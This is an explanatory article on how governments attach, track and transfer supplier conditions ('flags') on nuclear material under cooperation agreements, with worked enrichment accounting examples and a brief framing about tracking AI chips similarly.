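# Obligated Nuclear Material: How Supplier Conditions Are Tracked by Flag, and Whether Chips or Compute Could Be Tracked the Same Way

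## What an obligation on nuclear material is

Obligated nuclear material is uranium, plutonium or thorium that one country has supplied to another, or processed for it, on conditions that last for as long as the material remains usable. The supplying government sets the conditions in a nuclear cooperation agreement, a treaty with the government that receives the material. Officials record them as "flags" against quantities of material in their accounts. An Australian flag on ten tonnes of uranium in Japan means that Japan has promised Australia, for instance, that nobody will make a weapon from it and that it will not go to a third country without Australia's consent. Governments have kept these accounts for decades, even as plants mix uranium from different suppliers and the material changes owners many times. The practice has some relevance to advanced AI chips, because governments that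 restrict their export also want their conditions to hold after a buyer has resold the chips, moved them or rented them out by the hour.

### The fuel cycle and the mixing of material

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and only 0.711% of it is uranium-235, the isotope whose fission drives most power reactors. A mine and its mill turn ore into a concentrate, U3O8. A conversion plant turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when warmed, and an enrichment plant separates that gas into a stream richer in uranium-235 and a leftover stream of depleted uranium. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor usually contains between 3% and 5% uranium-235. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into oxide pellets and loads them into fuel assemblies. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Spent fuel therefore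 still contains usable uranium as well as plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate chemically for use in fresh fuel.

Suppliers of uranium ask for a say over enrichment and reprocessing in particular, because both can produce material for bombs. Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium has over 90%. Plutonium from a reprocessing plant can go into a bomb without any enrichment.

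Few countries have every kind of plant needed to make nuclear fuel, so uranium tends to cross several borders between mine and reactor. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counted conversion plants in five countries and commercial enrichment plants in seven (*Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market*, 2015). Of the 57 million pounds of uranium delivered for US reactors in 2015, 6% came from American mines and 47% from Australia or Canada, according to US energy statistics in *Nuclear Material* (2016), a Government Accountability Office audit.

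Fuel cycle plants do not keep each customer's uranium separate, because uranium is fungible. Any natural UF6 that meets the industry specification can replace the same quantity of any other. Operators feed material from different owners into the plant together, then allot each customer an equivalent amount of the output in their accounts. The World Nuclear Association compares this to a bank account, where the notes a customer withdraws are not the ones they deposited. If one utility delivers 60 tonnes of natural UF6 to an enrichment plant and another delivers 40, each is due the enriched uranium that its own tonnage would yield, but neither can ask for its own atoms because the plant can no longer identify them.

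A utility loses nothing by this, but it is a problem for a government that has attached conditions to the 60 tonnes, because the conditions no longer apply to a particular lot of uranium. Governments solve it by attaching the conditions to a quantity in the accounts and agreeing on rules (equivalence and proportionality) for which part of the output carries the flag.

### What an obligation is, and what it is not

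An obligation is a condition on the use of nuclear material that the supplying government requires and the importing government accepts under their agreement. GAO calls material and equipment subject to such conditions "obligated" and the rest "unobligated." One batch can carry several governments' flags.

The agreement creates the conditions, and a second document, the administrative arrangement, usually sets out how to count the material. *Australia's network of nuclear cooperation agreements*, a page from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), describes the arrangement behind each of Australia's treaties as a confidential document of less than treaty status. Waiting for one can delay trade for years. Australia's agreement with India came into force in November 2015, but the two governments did not finalise the administrative arrangements required for exports until 2026, as World Nuclear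 News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* reported.

Obligations are separate from the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA uses material accounts, seals, cameras and inspections to check whether all declared material is still present and in peaceful use. DFAT notes that these safeguards "are generally not concerned with origin attribution", that is, with who supplied the material. The agency does not enforce obligations or take part in exchanges of them. Obligations add conditions that IAEA safeguards lack, such as the supplier's right to refuse a retransfer. The two systems are connected because supplier governments nearly always require IAEA safeguards as one of their conditions, and because both rely on measurements at the same material balance areas, which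 are sites or parts of sites where operators account for all material that enters, leaves and remains.

How much a flag adds depends on the country. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, so a promise to use one supplier's share peacefully overlaps heavily with what the state has already promised everyone. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under a "voluntary offer". They have civil and military programmes side by side, and the flag marks foreign uranium as belonging to the civil one. For example, energy officials told GAO auditors that only unobligated low-enriched uranium could go into the reactor fuel that the United States uses to make tritium, a hydrogen isotope that boosts the power of its warheads.

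Mining origin is the country where a company mined and milled the uranium, and it never changes. It does not determine which flags the uranium carries. When GAO wrote, Namibia and Uzbekistan had no cooperation agreement with the United States, and their uranium arrived there with no obligation on it.

Customs origin can change as uranium is processed, and two countries can disagree about it. Customs authorities assign it to the country where the last substantial transformation took place. If a French plant converts Namibian concentrate to UF6, some authorities will treat the UF6 as French, but Canada, which does not count conversion as a substantial transformation, will still treat it as Namibian. If a British plant then enriches it, it generally becomes British. Governments use origin mostly for trade policy. From the early 1990s, for example, the United States and the European Union used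 it to limit imports of uranium and enrichment from Russia. The World Nuclear Association says that people outside the industry often confuse origin with obligation, and it stresses that exchanging flags between two quantities of uranium changes neither kind of origin.

Ownership is a matter of private law. A utility can buy uranium outright and still need a foreign government's consent to send it for reprocessing. If two companies swap title to two batches in different places, each company takes on whatever flags its new batch carries. In a flag swap, the batches exchange flags in the accounting records, and each company keeps the batch it already owned.

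These questions can have different answers for the same batch. For example, an American plant might enrich uranium from a Namibian mine for a Japanese utility. The uranium's mining origin is Namibia, its customs origin in most jurisdictions is the United States, and a Japanese company owns it. Once in Japan, it is under IAEA safeguards, like all other nuclear material there. It also carries an American flag, because US policy is that enrichment in the United States brings a customer's uranium under the relevant American agreement.

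### What the three main suppliers require

Most commercially important flags come from the United States, Canada and Australia. The table lists these countries' main conditions, as summarised by the World Nuclear Association in 2015. The US entries also draw on GAO, and the Australian entries on *Australia's Uranium Export policy*, by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO).

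| Condition | United States | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | No nuclear explosive device or research on one; agreements generally bar any military purpose | No nuclear explosive purpose | No weapon, other explosive device or other military use, including naval propulsion |
| Safeguards | IAEA safeguards on the material and on what it produces; on all peaceful nuclear activities in states without nuclear weapons | IAEA safeguards, on the whole programme in states without nuclear weapons; substitute safeguards if these lapse | As for Canada, and the state must also have an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access |
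| Physical protection | Adequate security measures | Agreed minimum levels | Adequate protection, to recognised international standards |
| Retransfer to a third country | Prior consent | Prior consent | Prior consent |
| Reprocessing | Prior consent | Prior consent, also for storing and using the separated plutonium | Prior consent |
| Enrichment | Prior consent for any enrichment | Prior consent at 20% uranium-235 or more | Prior consent beyond 20% uranium-235 |

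The three lists are similar and differ mainly in how much each condition covers. The American consent right applies to enrichment to any level and to alteration of the material, while Canada and Australia set the threshold for enrichment at 20%. Australia lists naval propulsion among the forbidden uses. Canada's entry on peaceful use is the narrowest, but the association's summary is too brief to infer that Canada permits other military uses.

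In all three cases the conditions also apply to material produced in the reactor. Plutonium that forms in Australian-flagged fuel also carries an Australian flag, under the rules of proportionality. Without that extension, a consent right over reprocessing would be of little use, because the plutonium did not exist when the uranium left Australia.

Suppliers have given many of their regular customers consent in advance for a whole programme of activity, which makes the need for consent less of an obstacle. Australia has done so for reprocessing by Switzerland, Japan and the countries of Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Canada has similar terms with Euratom and Japan, and American agreements with the same two partners contain generic consent for reprocessing and for many transfers. Without such an arrangement, a utility has to wait for a decision on each case, and the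 World Nuclear Association reports that some utilities avoid obligated material for that reason. The association represents the companies that handle the paperwork, so it has reason to emphasise the burden, but GAO also heard of buyers preferring uranium with few or no flags when it interviewed American fuel companies.

### Where the conditions came from

Most of these conditions took their present form in the 1970s. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, which showed that a promise of peaceful use might not rule out such tests. Later agreements therefore prohibit all nuclear explosive devices, whatever their intended purpose.

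Canada announced stricter export terms in December 1974. Two years later it ruled out new contracts with states that had no nuclear weapons unless they had joined the NPT or accepted safeguards on their entire nuclear programme. Australia had large uranium deposits and was deciding whether to export uranium, and on what terms. It set up the office that became ASNO in July 1974, after ratifying the NPT, and published the principles of its export policy in 1977, the year to which ASNO still traces the current policy. The earliest of Australia's agreements now in force is with South Korea and dates from May 1979.

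The United States has signed nuclear cooperation agreements since the 1950s under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, so they are called "123 agreements". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 rewrote that section to list the terms new agreements must contain, including rights of consent over retransfer, reprocessing and enrichment. It also made safeguards on a state's whole nuclear programme a condition of major nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons, and required the president to seek the same terms in the older agreements.

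### Who keeps the books, and for how many agreements

In the United States the ledger is the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). It is managed by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's warheads. The department shares the cost with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil plants. GAO put the running cost in 2016 at about $4 million a year, for a system that took in reports from some 420 entities and processed about a million transaction records annually. NMMSS covers 17 nuclear materials but records foreign obligations on only six: natural, enriched and depleted uranium, uranium-233, plutonium and thorium. It began accounting for obligations on 1 October 2003, 25 years after the 1978 act.

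In the European Union, Euratom's safeguards directorate in Luxembourg tracks flags across all the member states as if they were one country. It identifies each set of obligations by a letter code, so what Americans in the trade call an obligation exchange, Europeans call a code swap.

Australia, by contrast, mainly tracks its own flagged material abroad. It has no nuclear power plants and little need to track foreign flags at home. ASNO follows Australian-obligated nuclear material (AONM) from country to country in a database called NUMBAT (Nuclear Material Balances and Tracking), which ASNO's *Annual Report 2023–24* describes as custom-built. The same uranium can therefore appear in the accounts of both the country that holds it and the country whose flag it carries, and the two governments have to make their figures agree.

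The number of agreements behind these ledgers has grown slowly. The United States had 22 in force in June 2016. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, last updated in July 2025, lists 26. Egypt and South Africa are no longer on the list, and Mexico, Norway, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and the United Kingdom have joined it. The March–April 2026 issue of the Foreign Service Journal also gave a total of 26, covering 50 countries. That figure may soon be out of date. The United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia on 22 July 2026, and the National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation With the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that it was submitted to Congress for a 90-day review. The American Nuclear Society's *United States, Armenia reach agreement on nuclear cooperation* reports that the United States has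 also signed an agreement with Armenia.

Australia has 25 agreements in force, covering 43 countries and Taiwan, by ASNO's count. The Euratom agreement alone covers 27 of those countries. Some partners are covered by more than one agreement. Three of the agreements are with the United States, including one on a laser enrichment technology and one on supply to Taiwan, and two are with China. Finland, Sweden, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary each have their own treaty in addition to the Euratom agreement.

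## Attaching a flag, and when it comes off

A nuclear cooperation agreement defines the items it covers, starting with the uranium that one partner ships to the other. Many agreements also cover material that has passed through equipment the supplier exported. Some governments also attach a flag when a plant on their territory processes a foreign customer's uranium. The agreements set out when the conditions stop applying to an item, and which conditions continue if the agreement ends.

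### Imports

For a flag to attach, material must cross a border and the two sides must document the transfer in writing. The 1996 agreement between the United States and Euratom (*Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy*, Official Journal of the European Communities, 1996) applies to material from the moment it enters the receiver's territory, directly or through a third country, but only if the supplier has given written notice of the transfer and the receiver has acknowledged it in writing. Australia's newer agreement with Euratom (*Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2011)243*, EU Monitor, 2011) is stricter, because the receiving authority must confirm in writing that it will hold the material subject to the agreement.

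*Obligations Accounting*, Hembree's training presentation for NMMSS users, describes the American routine. A company applies for a licence, and the foreign government sends the US government a "prior notification". This covers whether the material will be subject to the agreement on arrival, whether the proposed recipient has authority to hold it, and whether the recipient accepts responsibility for protecting it. The US government acknowledges the message, and a further exchange confirms the transfer. Officials also notify the receiving plant and the NMMSS staff, so that the staff can compare that notice with the plant's own report.

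Martyn's *Foreign Obligations*, another presentation on the system, reproduces a notice of this kind from 2013. In it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission forwarded two Euratom notices to an American organisation, with shipment dates, masses and any third-country flags. The third-country entries transfer an Australian or Canadian flag from Euratom's books to the American ones.

Without an agreement nobody sends a notice, which is why Namibian uranium reached the United States unflagged. But an agreement does not guarantee a flag. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Foreign Obligation Codes* lists the codes that American facilities use to record flags. It has no code for Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, although Kazakhstan has had an American agreement since November 1999. It has one for Chile, which is not among the partners that the Department of Energy lists. The commission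 refers facilities to the NMMSS staff for current codes, so a code for Kazakhstan may have been added since.

Uranium can also arrive as a minor component of another material, such as copper concentrate. Australia's agreement with Euratom covers that uranium only if the recipient recovers it for nuclear purposes and the shipping side has given notice that the recovery is relevant to the agreement.

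### Processing for a foreign customer

Under a toll contract, a customer keeps ownership of its uranium and pays a plant to process it. The main suppliers disagree about whether this processing should attach a flag. The World Nuclear Association reports that Canada does not apply its export conditions to material imported for toll conversion and then re-exported. The United States flags uranium that it enriches for foreign customers and extends this policy to toll conversion and fabrication.

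Suppose two Japanese utilities each buy concentrate from Namibia, and one has it converted in Canada and the other in the United States. The UF6 converted in Canada reaches Japan without a Canadian flag, but the UF6 converted in the United States has an American flag, so the American conditions on retransfer and reprocessing apply to it. The two lots are otherwise interchangeable. The association adds that flags can even come from countries where the material was "simply stored or in transit".

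### Equipment and technology

Equipment can bring a flag to material that never came from the supplier. In the US–Euratom agreement, the conditions on safeguards and peaceful use extend to enriched uranium and plutonium "used in or produced through the use of" equipment that one side transferred to the other. If a European utility runs a reactor bought from the United States under the agreement, any enriched uranium used in the reactor becomes subject to the agreement, even if it came from elsewhere, and so does the plutonium that forms in it. Heavy water, which some reactors use to slow down neutrons, has the same effect. The agreement defines equipment narrowly, as a complete reactor or any other item that both authorities have designated, so an American pump in a French reactor would not normally count.

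Australia's agreements set different thresholds for flagging material made with supplied equipment. Its agreement with Euratom requires the equipment to be "wholly responsible" for producing, processing or using the material. Its August 2018 agreement with the United Kingdom, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Cooperation in the peaceful uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018), requires only "a direct and substantial connection", and it counts technology as well as hardware. It also covers equipment that a recipient makes with supplied technology. A flag could therefore pass from drawings to a machine, and from the machine to uranium that neither country mined. American law has a similar reach. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress, write that American agreements must require consent to enrich or reprocess any material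 in a plant that contains transferred American nuclear technology.

Twelve of the NMMSS flags on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list name a plant. They include the words "LES Centrifuge Enrichment", after Louisiana Energy Services, whose plant in New Mexico uses centrifuges of European design. One of the twelve names no country, because the obligation comes from the machines and applies to any uranium that goes through them.

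### A batch with four flags

Flags accumulate as uranium moves from country to country. A batch from an Australian mine might reach an American reactor by way of Canada, Europe and Japan. It gets an Australian flag when it arrives in Canada. Toll conversion there would not add a Canadian flag, but if a Canadian company buys the concentrate and exports the UF6 as its own, the UF6 enters the European Union with both flags. A Dutch plant enriches it, and Euratom attaches its own flag when the enriched uranium leaves for a fuel fabricator in Japan. Japan attaches another when the finished fuel assemblies leave for the United States. By then four authorities have conditions on the same uranium, and an American company that wanted to send the spent fuel abroad might need consent from all of them.

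If each flag had a separate entry, material with four flags would be counted four times. NMMSS avoids this by giving each combination of flags its own code. The code is 31 for Australia alone, 32 for Canada alone, 87 for both, and 88 for Australia, Canada and Euratom together. Facilities use these codes to report transactions and a parallel set (85, 86, I1 and I2 for the same four cases) to report their material balance.

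The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list has 39 numbered codes, 28 of them for combinations of flags. A version from September 2010, which Martyn reproduces, has 31. The eight codes added since then all involve Russia, whose agreement with the United States took effect in January 2011. The flags for Australia, Canada, Euratom and Japan can appear in 15 ways, alone or together, and the list has codes for 13 of them. It has no code for Australia, Canada and Japan, and the only code for all four, 77, is limited to material enriched by LES. The four-flag batch from the Dutch plant would therefore need a new code.

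Martyn lists "too many codes" first among the system's problems. The codes are also easy to confuse. Hembree's slides give both 81 and 87 as Australia/Japan, but the commission's list gives 87 as Australia/Canada.

When material crosses the Atlantic, someone has to translate Euratom's letter codes into NMMSS numbers. Martyn gives the conversion:

| Flags on the material in Europe | Euratom letter | NMMSS code on arrival | Flags in the NMMSS code |
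|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Euratom | A | 33 | Euratom |
| Canada, Euratom | C | 92 | Canada, Euratom |
| Canada, United States, Euratom | D | 92 | Canada, Euratom |
| Australia, Euratom | S | 91 | Australia, Euratom |
| Australia, United States, Euratom | T | 91 | Australia, Euratom |

The American flag disappears in the translation because NMMSS records only the obligations the United States owes to other governments. Japan's system is more detailed. It has separate letters for England and Euratom and, unlike NMMSS, distinguishes material that arrived under Japan's 1968 agreement with the United States from material that arrived under the 1988 agreement.

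In Article 15 of the 1996 agreement, the two sides agreed to try to avoid problems from overlapping obligations and to promote multilateral talks on a solution, but the list of combinations of obligations has grown since.

### How a flag ends

Under the US–Euratom agreement, material stays subject to the conditions until the authorities determine, by procedures in the administrative arrangement, that it has left the receiving side's jurisdiction or that nobody can use or recover it any more.

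Some of the material is destroyed in use, such as uranium-235 that fissions in a reactor. Hembree lists fission and the radioactive decay of plutonium among the events that may call for an entry in the obligation accounts. Other material still exists but cannot practicably be recovered, such as traces in a plant's waste. Spent fuel would not normally count as unrecoverable.

Australia's agreements with Euratom and the United Kingdom leave this judgement largely to the IAEA. If the agency determines that material is no longer usable or recoverable, and so ends safeguards on it, the parties apply that finding to the flag as well. The agency can therefore end an Australian flag even though it does not track flags. If the agency has made no determination, the British agreement allows the two nuclear authorities to make one on the same principles. Both agreements also let the parties jointly decide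 to release an item from the conditions.

When material goes to a third country with consent, the flag comes off in one country's books and should reappear in another's. The United States and Euratom exchange lists of countries to which the other side may send various kinds of material. A country can be on the American list only if it has its own cooperation agreement with the United States, which can then cover the flagged material. The two sides have also promised to seek confirmation from each listed country that it will hold the material under that agreement. But they can add a country before it confirms, so a flag could come off in one set of books without reappearing in the next.

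Suppliers can also decide case by case. In 2023–24 ASNO's director general approved individual transfers to Ukraine of fuel assemblies containing AONM, basing each approval on a risk assessment. The fuel was for reactors under Ukrainian control and outside the conflict zone.

A supplier may also have the right to take its material back. The US–Euratom agreement gives either side this right if the other abandons its IAEA safeguards agreement without an equivalent replacement, but the side that demands the return must pay fair market value for the material and the costs of removing it.

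### Conditions that outlast the agreement

Most cooperation agreements run for 30 or 40 years, but plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Negotiators therefore include clauses that keep some conditions in force after an agreement ends. American law requires this for one condition. Kerr and Nikitin note that a partner must guarantee that safeguards on transferred material and equipment "continue in perpetuity".

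Under the survival clause in the Australia–UK agreement, termination or suspension "for any reason shall not release the Parties from obligations" on peaceful use, safeguards, security, retransfer, enrichment, reprocessing and reporting. The clause covers items "transferred while this Agreement was in force", but the agreement also applies to older stock that arrived under earlier treaties. Read literally, the clause might leave that older stock unprotected if the agreement ended. The governments could prevent this by a joint decision, and a tribunal might not read the clause so strictly.

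The US–Euratom clause is narrower. The rules on safeguards, peaceful use, physical protection and retransfer "shall continue in effect" whatever happens. The rules on reprocessing, enrichment and the storage of separated plutonium, the activities that worry suppliers most, do not continue automatically. The two sides must start talks within a month of a notice of termination and decide jointly which of these rules should stay in force.

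If the two sides cannot agree, the rules of the older agreements still apply to a quantity of material equal to the stock carried over from before 1996. The clause specifies a quantity because nobody could still identify the original uranium. An arbitral tribunal decides the rest under international law, and the whole agreement stays in force until it rules, despite the notice. If the tribunal decides that the extra conditions should lapse, either side may demand its material back.

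### The United Kingdom leaves Euratom

Britain's departure from Euratom changed the legal position of flagged material that stayed in Britain. British plants had held American-flagged material under the US–Euratom agreement, which applies to the territories where the Euratom Treaty is in force. Under that agreement, when a country joins Euratom, Euratom's terms replace the country's existing nuclear supply terms with the United States, but there is no provision for a country that leaves. Without a new agreement, flagged uranium in England would have been outside the territory covered by the agreement that governed it.

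The two governments signed a replacement on 4 May 2018. They say in its preamble that they wish to continue the cooperation they had under the 1996 agreement (UK government, 2018). The replacement took effect on 31 December 2020, the day Britain's transition period ended, and runs for 30 years.

Under the 2018 Australia–UK agreement, existing material still subject to the two countries' 1979 agreement would come under the new one automatically. Material subject to the Australia–Euratom agreement would do so only if it was in one of the two countries and the governments "mutually determined" that it should. Officials therefore had to agree on how much of the Australian-flagged material in Euratom's accounts was British. The answer depended partly on bookkeeping, because operators can exchange flags between sites in different member states.

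Britain's departure from Euratom also affects foreign ledgers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's code list still shows the United Kingdom as a Euratom member and has no separate code for it. Before the split, uranium from an English enrichment plant would have entered NMMSS under Euratom's flag. Shipments under the new agreement need their own flag.

### Australian uranium in Russia

Australia has stopped supplying uranium to Russia, but a halt in supply does not end a flag. The World Nuclear Association says the conditions in Australia's treaties are essentially the same across countries, although the wording varies. If the Russian treaty follows the British one, AONM already in Russia keeps its flag until it is consumed, becomes irrecoverable, or leaves the country with Australia's consent. NMMSS, the American ledger, has codes for material with both Australian and Russian flags, so it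 can record such uranium if it arrives from Russia.

Enforcement is harder because the usual remedy in Australia's treaties is to suspend or cancel further transfers, and Australia has already stopped its transfers to Russia. The British agreement also allows a supplier to demand its material back, but a government that had broken its promises might well refuse. Because IAEA safeguards cover only selected Russian facilities, Australia also relies heavily on Russia's own accounts of where the material is.

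### What became of the 1996 US–Euratom agreement

The US–Euratom agreement took effect on 12 April 1996 for 30 years. Under Article 14, it "shall continue in force thereafter for additional periods of five years each" unless one side gives six months' written notice before a period ends. The World Nuclear Association's 2015 report was therefore not quite right to say that the agreement "expires" in April 2026. Notice to end it then would have had to arrive by about 12 October 2025. Kerr and Nikitin's primer of 3 September 2026 still lists the agreement with automatic five-year renewals and mentions no notice. It does not record the renewal itself, but the treaty requires no further step. The agreement has therefore almost certainly been renewed until April 2031, and the next chance to give notice will come in the autumn of 2030.

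The previous changeover was less smooth. According to CORDIS's *Renewal of EURATOM/US Agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation*, the agreement then in force was due to expire on 31 December 1995, more than three months before its successor began. The new agreement therefore applied retroactively to the inherited stock, from the day the earlier agreements ended, and both sides had to approve the inventory.

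Some American agreements do lapse. Hembree counted Egypt, South Africa, Bangladesh and Colombia as partners in September 2014, and all four have since dropped off the American list. Whether American conditions still apply to any flagged material in those countries depends on whatever survival terms the old agreements contained. Argentina's agreement ends in October 2027 unless the two governments agree to extend it. The agreements with Ukraine and Kazakhstan end in 2029, and the one with Indonesia in 2031. Kerr and Nikitin show no renewal terms for these last three, so continuing any of them would take a new agreement and another review by Congress.

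## Carrying a flag through mixing, enrichment and irradiation

Between the time a flag attaches at the border and the time it ends, plants blend the uranium, separate it into enriched and depleted streams, and turn some of it into plutonium. After each step, accountants must work out how much of the output carries the flag, and which part. They use proportionality to calculate the amount and equivalence to assign it to particular material, even though nobody can trace the original atoms.

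### The wording of the two rules

Proportionality gives a flag the same share of what comes out of a process as it had of what went in:

flagged output = total output × (flagged input ÷ total input)

Australia put this rule into its treaty on uranium sales to China, DFAT's *Agreement … on the Transfer of Nuclear Material* (2006). Under Article III, when a plant mixes flagged material with other material, the treaty covers "an amount equivalent to the proportion" of flagged material in the total. It applies the same rule to material that forms in a reactor.

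Equivalence allows one quantity to stand in for another. For uranium, two quantities are equivalent if they contain the same amount of uranium-235:

weight of batch 1 × its uranium-235 content = weight of batch 2 × its uranium-235 content

DFAT's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* gives the current Australian wording. When AONM loses its separate identity, for example through mixing, "an equivalent quantity of that material is designated as AONM". Officials can determine the quantity by calculation, by measurement or from the plant's operating data, and they may not accept lower-quality material in its place. Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* reproduces an older statement in which the country's safeguards office also says that nobody may use equivalence to get around safeguards on peaceful use.

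Article III of the Chinese treaty fixes an amount of material but does not identify the cylinders or fuel assemblies that make it up, so in practice somebody has to pick them.

### Enriching 1,000 kg of uranium

Suppose a European enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 400 kg carries an Australian flag and 600 kg carries none. The plant produces uranium enriched to 4.5% and leaves tails (the depleted stream) at 0.25%. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the weights of the two output streams must add up to the weight of the feed, and so must the uranium-235 in them. Together these two conditions determine the amount of product:

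product = feed × (feed % − tails %) ÷ (product % − tails %)

product = 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.25) ÷ (4.5 − 0.25) = 108.5 kg

The other 891.5 kg is tails. The Australian flag covered 40% of the feed, so it covers 40% of each output.

| | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 content | Uranium-235 (kg) | Australian-flagged uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 in the flagged part (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 | 0.711% | 7.110 | 400 | 2.844 |
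| Product | 108.5 | 4.5% | 4.881 | 43.4 | 1.952 |
| Tails | 891.5 | 0.25% | 2.229 | 356.6 | 0.892 |

The uranium-235 columns serve as a check. Product and tails together contain 7.110 kg of uranium-235, the same as the feed, and their flagged parts contain 2.844 kg, the same as the flagged feed.

Enrichment records can balance by total weight even when the uranium-235 does not balance. Hembree's training slides include an invented example in which a facility enters 40 kg of natural uranium as used up in enrichment, 38 kg of enriched uranium containing 1 kg of uranium-235 as gained, and 2 kg of depleted uranium as gained. The total weights match, but 40 kg of natural uranium contains only 0.28 kg of uranium-235, so the entries are impossible if they describe one run. Producing that much enriched uranium at 0.25% tails would take about 196 kg of natural uranium feed. The slide was meant to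 show where the entries go, so its numbers did not need to be realistic, but a check on total weight would miss the same error in a real ledger.

The flagged quantity also depends on the tails figure. If the same plant ran at 0.20% tails, it would get 118.8 kg of product from the same feed. The Australian share would still be 40%, but that would be 47.5 kg instead of 43.4 kg. Two governments reconciling their accounts would therefore have to use the same tails figure as well as the same share.

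Most of the flagged uranium ends up in the tails. ASNO counted 238,741 tonnes of AONM abroad at the end of 2023, of which 150,546 tonnes, or 63%, was depleted uranium. It has little commercial value, but an enrichment plant can process it again, a reactor can turn it into plutonium, and armies use it in munitions. The treaty with China explicitly prohibits its use in munitions.

According to the World Nuclear Association, Euratom may impose its own obligations on material that it exports to the United States or Canada, under its agreements with those countries. Enrichment in the European Union does not add Euratom's flag automatically. If the plant ships all 108.5 kg to an American fuel fabricator and Euratom imposes its obligations, its flag covers the whole shipment, whoever supplied the feed. The fabricator would record 43.4 kg under the code for Australia and Euratom together, and 65.1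 kg under the code for Euratom alone. The tails stay in Europe, with the Australian flag on 356.6 kg of them.

### What counts as an equal quantity

Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction, so governments compare batches of uranium by how much fissile uranium-235 they contain rather than by total weight. A batch of 100 kg at 4% and a batch of 80 kg at 5% each contain 4 kg of uranium-235, so they are equal for the purposes of a flag. American facilities therefore report both total uranium and uranium-235 for enriched uranium, but only total weight for natural and depleted uranium.

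Companies swapping ownership of enriched uranium would not treat the two batches as equal, because they compare the natural uranium and the separative work (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) that went into each. At 0.25% tails, the batch at 4% took about 813 kg of natural uranium and 583 units of separative work. The batch at 5% took about 824 kg and 634 units, so it would cost more. A flag can still move between them without compensation, because each owner keeps its own uranium.

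The two batches also produce different amounts of plutonium. Plutonium forms from uranium-238, and the larger batch contains 96 kg of it while the smaller one contains 76 kg. A flag that moves from the batch at 4% to the batch at 5% still covers 4 kg of uranium-235 but about a fifth less uranium-238. The difference in plutonium is smaller than a fifth, because utilities tend to leave richer fuel in the reactor for longer, so it produces more plutonium per kilogram.

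Governments count plutonium by total grams, regardless of isotope, probably because almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes from a power reactor can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. Counting only the fissile isotopes would leave out material that a weapon-maker could use. Isotopic composition still matters, because plutonium with a high share of plutonium-239 is easier for a weapon-maker to work with. The American criteria for moving flags across borders include equivalent isotopic composition as well as equivalent quantity, and American officials consider exchanges involving plutonium case by case.

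Officials normally apply equivalence only within one category of material: depleted, natural, low-enriched or highly enriched uranium, or plutonium. In the worked example, the 43.4 kg of flagged product contains 1.952 kg of uranium-235, the same amount as 781 kg of the tails. Without the category limit, an operator could move the Australian flag from the product to those tails, and Australia's books would still show the same amount of uranium-235. But the flagged material would be enrichment waste, and 43.4 kg of uranium ready to be made into reactor fuel would be free of Australia's conditions.

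Low-enriched uranium covers everything from just above 0.711% to just below 20%, so the 43.4 kg at 4.5% would match 244 kg at 0.8% or 9.8 kg at 19.9%. The 19.9% uranium needs much less further enrichment to reach weapons grade, so authorities also require the two batches' enrichments to fall within a certain band. The association gives no figure for the band, but it notes that some authorities divide low-enriched uranium at 5%.

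The treaty and industry versions of proportionality give different results when a plant blends uranium of different enrichments. Suppose it blends 50 kg of flagged uranium at 5% with 50 kg of unflagged uranium at 3%, producing 100 kg at 4%. The treaty with China refers to the share of the "total quantity of nuclear material", which would normally mean weight, so 50 kg of the blend would be flagged. That 50 kg contains 2 kg of uranium-235, half a kilogram less than the flagged uranium contained before blending. The World Nuclear Association describes proportionality as working by the weight of the significant isotope, normally uranium-235. The flagged uranium supplied 2.5 kg of the 4 kg of uranium-235, so 62.5 kg of the blend would be flagged. The two methods agree in the enrichment example because all the feed was natural uranium with the same 0.711% uranium-235. The confidential administrative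 arrangements may specify which method applies to blends.

### Plutonium from flagged fuel

Once the American fabricator has made the 108.5 kg into fuel, a utility loads it into a reactor and plutonium starts to form. ASNO's figures give a rough idea of how much. At the end of 2023, Australia's partners held 21,547 tonnes of flagged low-enriched uranium and 232 tonnes of flagged plutonium in irradiated material, or about 1.1 kg of plutonium for every 100 kg of uranium. The yield of a particular reactor can differ from this ratio, because the uranium stock includes fuel that has never been in a reactor and the plutonium built up over decades from fuel of varying quality.

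At 1.1% plutonium, the used fuel in the example would contain about 1.2 kg of plutonium. The Australian flag covered 40% of the uranium, so it covers about 0.48 kg of the plutonium. Under the same rule, Euratom's flag would cover all 1.2 kg. Accountants also apply the rule to the remaining uranium. Hembree lists both the fission of uranium-235 and the production of plutonium among the events that may require an entry.

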